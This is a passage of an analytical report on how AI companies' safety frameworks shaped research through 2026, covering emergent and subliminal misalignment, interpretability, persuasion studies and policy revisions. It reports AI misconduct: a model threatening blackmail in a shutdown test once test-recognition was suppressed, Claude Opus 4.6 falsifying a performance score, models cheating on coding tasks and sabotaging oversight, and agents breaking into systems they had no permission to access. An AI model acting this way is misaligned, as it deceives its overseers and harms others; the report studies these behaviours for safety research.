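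### What Anthropic planned in March 2023

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, names six directions for safety research:

| Direction | What Anthropic wanted to do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | Work out a network's internal steps, so that staff could audit a model much as programmers review code | Active, and now part of release assessments |
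| Scalable oversight | Use AI models to help people supervise other models | Active; models play users and grade conversations in alignment assessments |
| Process-oriented learning | Reward a model for working in a sound way, not just for its results | Little public work under this name |
| Understanding generalisation | Learn how training produces behaviour, partly by tracing answers back to training data | Active; fellows and outsiders do much of the public work |
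| Testing for dangerous failure modes | Train bad tendencies into small models on purpose and study them | Active; Anthropic uses such models to test its assessments |
| Societal impacts | Measure how models affect people and society | Active, but outside the Responsible Scaling Policy |

Process-oriented learning, in which a model learns from a coach and has to justify each step, seems to have declined the most. In 2023 Anthropic thought it might be the most promising way to train safe systems up to and somewhat beyond human level. A model that learns only from results may succeed by methods nobody wanted. Since then, developers have nonetheless relied heavily on rewarding results, such as whether a program passes its tests, because this has made models much better at programming and mathematics. That success is a more likely reason for the decline than any evaluation a framework required.

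None of the six directions was specifically about biological weapons, so the filters and the uplift trial mostly added to the list rather than replacing something on it. The list can't show whether staff moved to them from the other directions, because a direction can stay active with half its former staff.

It is also an imperfect baseline. In the same document, Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly not to develop models beyond a capability threshold unless it could meet safety standards. Its leaders may have had those commitments in mind when they chose the research. Anthropic also expected to change its approach and move resources quickly as it learned more, so it might have dropped a direction even without pressure from a framework.

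### Emergent misalignment

One of the best-known recent findings about how models generalise began at Truthful AI, a small nonprofit in Berkeley. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), researchers there were studying whether language models can describe their own tendencies. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that had unlabelled security flaws. Afterwards the model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100 and its own alignment at 40.

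The researchers wondered whether the model really was misaligned. Jan Betley, one of them, mentioned the rating to his wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, who suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe. The model refused, but when the team asked it harmless questions, such as what to do when bored, it sometimes recommended expired medication or said that AI should enslave humans. It gave malicious answers 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 per cent of the time on a larger set. GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did.

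Betley called it a "totally accidental finding", and the team had to coin a term for it, "emergent misalignment". They then varied the conditions, much as Steinle describes. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless they asked it for code. Training on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, had a similar effect to training on insecure code.

Four months after the first paper, nine OpenAI researchers published a follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health and car maintenance. They also produced it with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model for wrong answers. Because a reward is a single number and carries much less information than thousands of written examples, they suggest that the training drew on a representation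 of bad behaviour that the model already had.

They found that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They selected 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen after the harmful training. They artificially strengthened each one to see how the model's behaviour changed, and chose the ten with the strongest effects. One of these is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

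It is less clear how often broad misalignment would emerge in ordinary training. Most of the harmful datasets were synthetic. With natural human-written data, Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. A laboratory that trains programming agents should probably worry more about this result than about broad misalignment.

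OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests using such features as an early warning during training. It also reports that 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring a model's misalignment score back to zero. OpenAI planned to use the work to audit its models. The monitoring it introduced in 2026 also inspects internal activity during training, though this doesn't show that one project led to the other.

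### Subliminal learning

Companies often train a "student" model on the output of a "teacher" model, usually to make a cheaper version. Cloud and colleagues wanted to know which of the teacher's traits the student picks up. The Decoder credits the work to several institutions, including Truthful AI and the Anthropic Fellows Program, which gives outside researchers temporary funding and mentoring.

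Researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it produce lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then trained a student model on the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Swissinfo's *Los modelos de IA pasan «subliminalmente» rasgos no deseados*, a report on the study's publication in *Nature* in April 2026. Misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way, and their students gave answers that encouraged crime and violence. The effect appeared mainly when the teacher and student came from the same original model.

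Cloud and colleagues could not fully explain the mechanism. In June 2026 two other groups offered more detailed accounts. Both concern low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

Here α controls the size of the correction, and the rank r limits how complicated it can be. If W₀ is a 4,000 by 4,000 table of numbers, it has 16 million entries, but B and A together have only 64,000 at rank 8. The correction can therefore represent only changes along a few directions.

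Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that instructing the teacher to love an animal acts much like adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. The student learns a similar vector by imitating the teacher. When the researchers removed the vector in one experiment while the teacher was generating the numbers used to train the student, the student learned almost none of the preference. This also explains why the trait rarely passes between different models, because each represents the same animal differently.

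Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning disappears when researchers train all of a model's weights, and that it depends heavily on context. They trained a student model to like wolves using one standard opening instruction. At the best LoRA rank, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with that instruction and 12.9 per cent without it, compared with 8.9 per cent before training.

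These results make subliminal learning less alarming than it first appeared, because a company can train all the weights or change the instructions. They don't settle the matter for commercial models, because Cloud and colleagues got many of their results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how it works. Blank and colleagues also found that students still picked up steering vectors when all the weights were trained, though more weakly and less consistently. None of the three main frameworks has a threshold for subliminal learning, and a developer could reasonably decide that none is needed.

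### Tracing the steps of a computation

Anthropic's interpretability staff kept working on the 2023 aim of following a network's internal steps. Some of them had found understandable circuits in vision models before they joined the company. In March 2025 they published a method for tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, gets from a question to an answer. They built a partial copy of the model out of features that are easier to interpret, then mapped which features influenced which others.

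When researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the model wrote rhyming verse, it selected possible rhymes before starting the line. In some math problems, the researchers suggested a wrong answer, and the model worked backwards from it while writing what looked like ordinary reasoning. This last result matters for safety because a model's written reasoning can misrepresent how it reached its answer.

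The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a short prompt took hours of work, so the method was too slow for most release assessments.

### A workspace inside Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) started from global workspace theory, an idea from neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain does most of its work in specialised systems that operate unconsciously, and a thought becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace that many of those systems can use. People can usually put such thoughts into words, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for patterns inside Claude that were ready to influence what it might say. All 16 authors are from Anthropic, according to Liang's (2026) slides summarising the paper.

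Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change at one stage of processing (a "layer") would affect what the model says later:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the set of numbers representing the model's state at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is its final state at that position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues average over positions and over 1,000 pieces of text to separate what the model is generally ready to output from what it happens to be outputting in a particular text. Multiplying the current state by J_ℓ, then applying the model's usual final step, gives a ranked list of words.

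The words the lens shows often name something that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Anthropic's summary of the research, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), gives the example of asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens shows "spider" partway through the processing. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8, so the pattern helped produce the answer. When they removed the active contents of the workspace, Claude still wrote fluently, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

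Researchers also used the lens to study a safety test, an artificial scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. The model never did so, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" as the model read the scenario. After the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising the test, though such interventions can also disturb a model in other ways.

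Another of Anthropic's examples came from its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model falsified a performance score instead of improving the system it was working on. The lens showed "manipulation" while the model wrote the false numbers. The audit provided a useful case for basic research, and the research produced a tool that auditors could use on later models. A laboratory that kept its auditors and researchers apart might have missed both benefits.

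The lens works best for ideas that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues believe it captures the workspace only approximately. They also point out that Claude lacks some features of the brain's workspace, such as separate processors that exchange signals in loops. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

### Google DeepMind's more practical approach

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, by contrast, became less exploratory in 2025. In March it reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and it cut back its basic research on the autoencoders. In December the team, led by Neel Nanda, said it would move away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and toward problems whose solutions would help make advanced AI safe.

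One of the team's reasons was that progress towards complete understanding had been disappointing. Another was that models had become capable enough for researchers to study worrying behaviour in them directly. The team also thought that interpretability researchers could easily fool themselves with an attractive explanation, so they should check each method on a task with a measurable result. It still wanted some open-ended exploration, but with a time limit and a practical test afterwards.

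These reasons concern science and usefulness, and they would apply in a laboratory with no framework. As in Bowman's plan, the preference for measurable work came from the researchers themselves. Researchers who favor the new approach have also continued to study puzzling results. Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who helped set out the approach, later worked with Blank and colleagues on subliminal learning, which began as little more than a strange result about owls.

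OpenAI had more success with sparse autoencoders in its study of emergent misalignment, so not all the evidence counts against them. OpenAI's task may have suited the tool particularly well, or the other team's task may have been the wrong one for it.

### How a model's character forms

Developers doing threshold-driven research have little need to explain where a model's character comes from, because they can test the finished model. The origins of a bad tendency matter more to someone who wants to prevent it in the next model. In 2023 Anthropic asked whether a model that plays a deceptive AI is repeating something from its training text or has learned the behaviour as part of its concept of an AI assistant, and nobody has a general answer yet.

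But laboratories have studied the subject. OpenAI's later paper *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that harmful training also weakens certain useful features, and that restoring some of them can make a model behave well again. Gurnee and colleagues compared Claude before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When a user mentioned a dangerous dose of medicine without realising the risk, the lens showed "WARNING" in the finished model while it was still processing the message, but in the earlier version only once the model began to reply.

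Gurnee and colleagues also trained Claude to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. This research on how values form came from the laboratory with perhaps the most demanding safety framework.

Outside researchers are working on the same problem with open models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before harmful fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activates the features involved and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Those stories are plausible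 sources, but proving the connection would require training a model without them.

The computing power such an experiment needs is probably the largest obstacle. Suppose Heron's main training used 100 units of computing power and its final training, which uses people's ratings, used 5. The developer could test whether the raters caused Heron's deference to doctors by repeating the final stage with different ratings, which would take 5 units. Testing whether medical textbooks caused it would mean repeating both stages without them, which would take 105. Outsiders face a further obstacle because the leading companies don't publish their training data, so Vetter and colleagues had to use an open collection.

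### Groups of interacting models

The evidence of neglect seems stronger for research on groups of models. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers and found none on the safety of interacting AI systems. Most capability thresholds also describe what one model can do, so a developer can meet them without learning how a thousand copies of Heron would behave together.

That count ended in July 2024, however, when few companies had many agents working together. The subject has since become more commercially important, and laboratories have done some relevant work. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in December 2025, one Claude agent ran a small office shop and another acted as its chief executive. The chief executive did little to improve the shopkeeper's judgement, which suggests that adding a second copy of a model is a poor substitute for oversight. OpenAI's framework also lists research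 on whether a model might collude with the models that monitor it. Such collusion is a narrow part of the subject, and a laboratory could study it thoroughly without learning how agents from different companies bargain or spread one another's mistakes.

Part of the problem is the number of combinations. If each test takes one day, testing every pair among six models takes 15 days, and testing every group of three another 20. Companies also have limited access to their competitors' unreleased models, and Delaney and colleagues mention the difficulty of assigning blame. A framework may contribute to the neglect by treating each developer's models separately, but these obstacles would exist without one.

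### Effects on users over several years

Strauss and colleagues found no company papers on addiction or on relationships with chatbots. Such gradual harms do not easily meet OpenAI's criteria for a Tracked Category.

OpenAI has nevertheless studied emotional effects outside its framework. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported a four-week randomised trial with nearly a thousand people. Those who chose to use ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. This doesn't show that the chatbot made them lonely, because lonely people may have used it more. The trial is still evidence that a laboratory with a framework can spare the resources for this kind of research.

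Four weeks is a short time for someone's judgement or friendships to change. A three-year study would be more informative, but participants would use many versions of the model, and the results would describe a product that no longer existed. Researchers would also need access to private conversations or have to rely on participants' memories. Companies also have a commercial reason not to look too hard for evidence that their most devoted customers would be better off using the product less.

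Universities have no frameworks, yet they have similarly neglected these questions, which is one of the better reasons to doubt that frameworks caused the gap. But the laboratories have the data, so they are still best placed to fill it.

### Checking strange results

An odd result attracts attention when it first appears, but finding out when it fails can take a long time. Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning in July 2025, and nearly a year passed before Nief and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, and Blank and colleagues showed how much it depended on the training method. That same month, Hughes was still introducing the original finding to Live Science readers in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (2026).

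Researchers checked emergent misalignment more quickly. OpenAI reproduced it within four months, and other researchers have since found it in several open models. The finding was also obviously useful to a company that fine-tunes models for customers. Researchers might take much longer to repeat an odd result with no clear application, such as Heron's deference to doctors.

Frameworks could make replication rarer by taking up the time of the people best able to do it. But academic science has long rewarded new results more than careful repetitions of old ones, so laboratories would probably neglect replication anyway. Frameworks may even help in some cases, because a company that relies on a finding in an assessment has a reason to make sure it is true.

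Secrecy is a more definite obstacle. Nief and colleagues turned to open models because they couldn't see how OpenAI's fine-tuning service worked. Anthropic released code for its research on the workspace, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. But nobody outside Anthropic can freely repeat the experiments on Claude itself without access to its weights.

Anthropic did get criticism early. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the workspace theory, describe several rounds of discussion in May and June with Jack Lindsey, one of the Anthropic paper's authors (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, 2026). Anthropic's paper changed partly in response to their questions. They could suggest tests, but Anthropic's staff still ran the experiments on Claude.

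## What happened to research when the policies changed

AI companies often revise their safety frameworks, and a revision that adds or removes a requirement sometimes comes close to an experiment on how the framework affects research. Outsiders can't run that experiment themselves. In 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about persuasion. Anthropic rewrote its policy in full in February 2026 and has since reported what happened to the goals it set. Later that year, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got into systems they had no permission to access, both companies redirected a lot of effort without first revising their frameworks.

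### Opposite decisions about persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, as Obsolete notes. The company removed persuasion in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists other ways of handling the risk, including the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

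OpenAI measures the capabilities in its Tracked Categories before every covered deployment, so the change removed a standing reason to test how persuasive each new model was. Investigating misuse is a different kind of research. Someone who uncovers a network of fake accounts learns who is misusing ChatGPT and how, but may never find out whether the accounts changed anyone's mind.

Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later, when it added its level for harmful manipulation. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes a representative who said the company had developed a new suite of evaluations involving human participants. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described a study of manipulation. The researchers first measured participants' attitudes on a subject, then randomly assigned each person to a group without AI or to one of two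 groups with it, called "explicit steering" and "non-explicit steering". The labels suggest that the two AI groups differed in whether the researchers explicitly told the model to manipulate people. Afterwards they measured attitudes again, looked for changes in behaviour and debriefed everyone.

The group without AI matters because people may change their minds regardless of what they read. Suppose, for example, that support for a policy rises by 6 points without AI, 10 with non-explicit steering and 11 with explicit steering. The model would then account for 4 of the 10 points, and telling it to manipulate people would add only one more.

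Google DeepMind measured how well manipulation works (efficacy) and how readily a model attempts it (propensity). The company's capability level for manipulation concerns what someone could misuse a model to do, so measuring propensity went beyond what the level strictly requires. This is a small piece of evidence that a threshold can coexist with research on a model's tendencies, and perhaps encourage it.

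Google DeepMind added a threshold and reported new experiments, while the company that dropped a threshold turned to monitoring. The timing makes it hard to credit the new level with the experiments, though. The representative told Axios about the evaluations on the day Google DeepMind published the level, so staff must have built them beforehand. They may have built them because they knew the level was coming, or the company may have added the level because it already had the tests.

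The law may also have influenced both companies. The European Union's Code of Practice, which treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, came out in July 2025, between the two decisions. By May 2026 OpenAI had included the subject in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements. The framework defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including election interference. For the other three risks it covers, OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and describes three tiers of capability. It does neither for manipulation because it is still in the early stages of developing an approach.

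A year after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, its formal method for assessing it was much less developed than its methods for the other risks. OpenAI's researchers may have kept studying persuasion for other reasons.

Researchers outside the companies kept studying AI persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. A donation is stronger evidence of persuasion than a survey answer because it costs the participant money.

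That result also bears on OpenAI's decision, because a Tracked Category has to be measurable, and Hackenburg and colleagues showed that researchers can measure at least some kinds of persuasion. Persuasion could still fail OpenAI's other criteria, since persuading someone to give to charity is very different from killing thousands of people. Outside research also means the public loses less knowledge if OpenAI does less of this work, but it can't replace a test that the company runs before deciding whether to release a model.

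### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's main reason for rewriting its policy was that the risk to society depends on every developer. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one company paused to build safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that governments have been slow to act on AI safety.

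The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, protecting model weights against government-backed attackers went from a future requirement to a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also began publishing Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals with target dates for its work on security, safeguards, alignment and policy.

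The Roadmap's goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its progress publicly and not to make a goal easier simply because it can't meet it. The company hoped the goals would create pressure to make progress, as the threat of a pause had under the old policy.

The loss of the pause commitment drew the strongest objections. Williams and Freund thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because a report of high risk would attract less attention than a broken promise to stop. However, they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the old policy contained an exception for cases where competitors lacked equivalent safeguards. On balance they preferred honesty about these limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that nothing in the new policy prevents the release of a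 finished model. In April Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, but it did not promise to.

Anthropic's removals from its policy are more informative about research than its additions, because a project that continues after its requirement is removed must have had some other support. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic removed the policy's references to cyber operations without explanation. It kept running cybersecurity evaluations anyway, and incidents during them contributed to its higher estimate of risk in September.

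Anthropic had also promised to write an affirmative case about misalignment once a model could automate entry-level research, but it dropped that promise. Its Risk Reports now contain much the same kind of argument, so the requirement has largely moved there. The cybersecurity work is a better test of whether research continues without a requirement, though Anthropic had many other reasons to continue it, including the danger itself and customers who want a model that finds bugs.

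### What became of the Roadmap's goals

The Roadmap had eight dated goals in February and five in October. Anthropic's archive of former goals and its later versions of the Roadmap give these totals:

| Area | February 2026 | October 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 2 | 1 | Anthropic finished two experimental projects; a broad programme of improvements continues |
| Safeguards | 3 | 1 | It finished a study of data retention and an automated red-teaming system; work on automated investigations of attacks continues |
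| Alignment | 1 | 0 | It retired the goal |
| Cross-cutting | 1 | 1 | Work on monitoring its internal AI development continues |
| Policy | 1 | 2 | It published a framework for policymakers and set two new goals |
| Total | 8 | 5 | Four completed, one retired, three continuing, two new |

The February figure for safeguards includes the data-retention study, because its purpose was to find out how keeping more data could improve them.

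The list of goals shrank mostly because Anthropic had finished work on it, so the shorter list isn't a sign that the company was doing less. After finishing the data-retention study, for example, Anthropic began a major project on the subject but decided against a new public goal because it expected other internal processes to keep the work moving. The change is still notable for alignment, the area closest to research on model behaviour, which went from one dated goal to none.

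The best direct evidence of one project displacing another comes from Anthropic's "moonshot" security research. In one project, staff were to build a very small version of the company's working environment under extreme protection, including networks isolated from the outside world, and measure how much the protection slowed people down. In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase by four and a half months, to 30 September, because it had moved the relevant resources to its broad programme of security improvements.

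Karnofsky had complained that, under the old policy, prominent controls drew attention away from smaller improvements. This time nearly the opposite happened, and Anthropic put smaller improvements ahead of the more exploratory work on isolated networks. It thought the smaller improvements would bring a greater safety benefit, and early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. That may well have been the right choice, but it shows that two safety goals on the same public list can compete for resources even when neither is binding.

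By October Anthropic considered both moonshot projects broadly successful. For the first, it had built prototype environments to test how much they would reduce productivity, but had prioritised other work over the matching physical security. In the second, staff built a system to check that a model's output came from a particular set of weights, which could reveal whether an attacker had tampered with the model. While developing it, they began signing all of the company's internal token traffic, which caught one rare, harmless fault.

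In February, Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could build an internal red-teaming system better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty combined. It met the goal almost three months early. The automated system and the human participants used the same eight questions to attack three generations of Anthropic's biological weapons filters. Across the 24 combinations of question and filter, the system beat the best human entry in 23 and equalled it in the other.

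It also took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. An engineer could therefore change a filter and know within two days whether the change had weakened it, instead of waiting for outsiders to find the problem. This would make it much easier to study how filters fail and to check whether one is good enough.

The number 24 overstates the breadth of the comparison, which repeats eight questions on related filters. A trick that works on one generation of filter may also work on the next. Anthropic's February goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the reported comparison covers only biological ones. Anthropic also set the goal and judged the result itself, a general weakness of the Roadmap that Williams and Freund had pointed out. It plans to publish more detail, which outsiders will need to assess the attacks.

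The alignment goal included a regular review of the data and rewards that Anthropic uses in the later stages of training, to catch serious conflicts with Claude's constitution. According to Anthropic, the review found no problems that existing reviews weren't already catching, and a recent repeat on another sample flagged nothing. Anthropic no longer runs the review routinely.

That saved effort, and a binding requirement might have kept staff repeating an unproductive check. But a clean result can mean either that the data is fine or that the review missed a problem. Anthropic designed the review to look for conflicts that Claude could detect, so it may miss faults that Claude can't recognise. In the experiments on subliminal learning, for instance, the harmful training data consisted of ordinary-looking numbers.

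Heron's developer could tell the two explanations apart by hiding 100 harmful examples in a sample and running the review. A clean result on the real data would be reassuring if the reviewers found 95 of the hidden examples, but would mean very little if they found ten. Anthropic's account of the review does not mention such a test.

Anthropic retired the rest of its alignment goal on 19 October, 18 days after the target date. It had fallen short on the planned tests with model organisms. It said it wanted more time to reflect on which goals are most effective for alignment. For now, it promises only to keep the public version of the constitution up to date.

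The contrast with red-teaming fits the economic theory well. The red-teaming goal had a clear endpoint, a human score to beat and a result that could be stated in one sentence, whereas nobody can measure how thoroughly a team has tested an argument about misalignment. Another, simpler explanation is that AI models were rapidly getting better at finding weaknesses in software, and the same progress may have made automated red-teaming easier and alignment harder to assess.

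Retiring the goal could help or harm exploratory research. Researchers who no longer have an October deadline can follow a puzzling result for longer, but they also lose a public promise they could cite when asking for computing power. Anthropic's policy still includes plans for systematic alignment assessments, so the work seems unlikely to stop, but the published record doesn't show whether it has grown or shrunk since October.

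### Whether the incidents of 2026 mattered more

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions during testing or training, in some cases breaking into other organisations' systems. Both companies responded by stopping some of their most commercially important work.

OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it had paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. After another incident in September, it paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Anthropic said in its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its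 higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

These interruptions were much larger than anything the Roadmap visibly caused. Neither company revised its main framework at the time. OpenAI was still using its April 2025 version, and Anthropic's latest revision dated from 8 July, before the disclosures, so a new policy text can't explain why the companies changed what they worked on that summer.

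However, OpenAI's existing framework may explain some of its caution in August. The framework called for a halt at the Critical level until OpenAI had specified safeguards, and OpenAI may have expected to give Astra that rating. The incidents and the threshold both concerned the hacking ability of the same generation of models, so it's hard to separate their effects.

The incidents moved people from product work to safety research, but both companies also stopped some evaluations, which are the most typical threshold-driven research. An exploratory study that needed OpenAI's most capable models to use tools would presumably have had to wait too. If Heron broke out of a test environment, its developer might pull engineers off both an uplift trial and a study of flattery to repair the environment, and neither project would have displaced the other.

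After the immediate repairs, some of the new effort went to studying behaviour, including OpenAI's work on monitorability and Anthropic's sandbox tests of its November models. The summer's events gave people good reason to want this research, although either company might have begun parts of it earlier.

Anthropic had also identified the need for better monitoring five months before the incidents. In February it set a policy goal of recording all its critical AI development work centrally and using AI to search the records for worrying behaviour, including by its own models. The target date was January 2027, so the full system was not yet in place when the incidents happened.

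The October revision of the Roadmap reflects the incidents less than one might expect. Anthropic added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of the computing platforms it runs, because it was building more of its own facilities. It also promised a proposal on how governments could support independent evaluators working inside AI companies, due on 15 December, and another on controlling the pace of AI development, due a month later. It set no new dated goal for research on why an agent exceeds its permissions.

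Incidents seem to have redirected more research effort immediately than policy revisions did. Policy may have a more lasting effect, since Anthropic has kept its filters for biological and chemical misuse running since May 2025, while a training pause ends after a few weeks. The new research on monitoring may last as long if it keeps enough support once the incidents are less recent.

### Why the comparisons are not experiments

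Companies revise their policies partly in response to research, not at random, so it is hard to tell whether a new policy changed the research that followed. Anthropic rewrote its policy after its evaluations had become hard to interpret and its leaders had concluded that they couldn't meet the upcoming requirements. Any change in its research after February could be due to those difficulties rather than the new policy.

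The revisions also changed several things at once. When OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, it introduced its Research Categories and expanded its automated evaluations. If a persuasion researcher began studying sandbagging the next month, she might have moved because persuasion had lost status or because sandbagging had gained it. Her manager might know which, but an outsider could not tell by comparing publications.

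The laboratories are also not independent of one another. Suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind each begin with six people studying persuasion, and two leave OpenAI for Google DeepMind after the policies change. OpenAI now has four and Google DeepMind has eight. Someone who uses Google DeepMind as the comparison would conclude that dropping the threshold reduced OpenAI's group by four researchers relative to Google DeepMind's, although only two people moved and the total is still twelve.

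Research also takes time to publish. Google DeepMind published its manipulation study six months after adding the level, but designing the experiment and recruiting participants may have taken much of that time, and planning could easily have begun before the level was added. The same delay affects the study of Claude's internal workspace, which Anthropic published in the same year as its rewrite. If a February 2026 policy reduced exploratory research, the drop might not show in publications until 2027.

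The incidents are even harder to use as a comparison, because every laboratory heard about them. A developer whose own agents had behaved perfectly may still have tightened its controls or changed its research plans the same week it learned of the break-ins.
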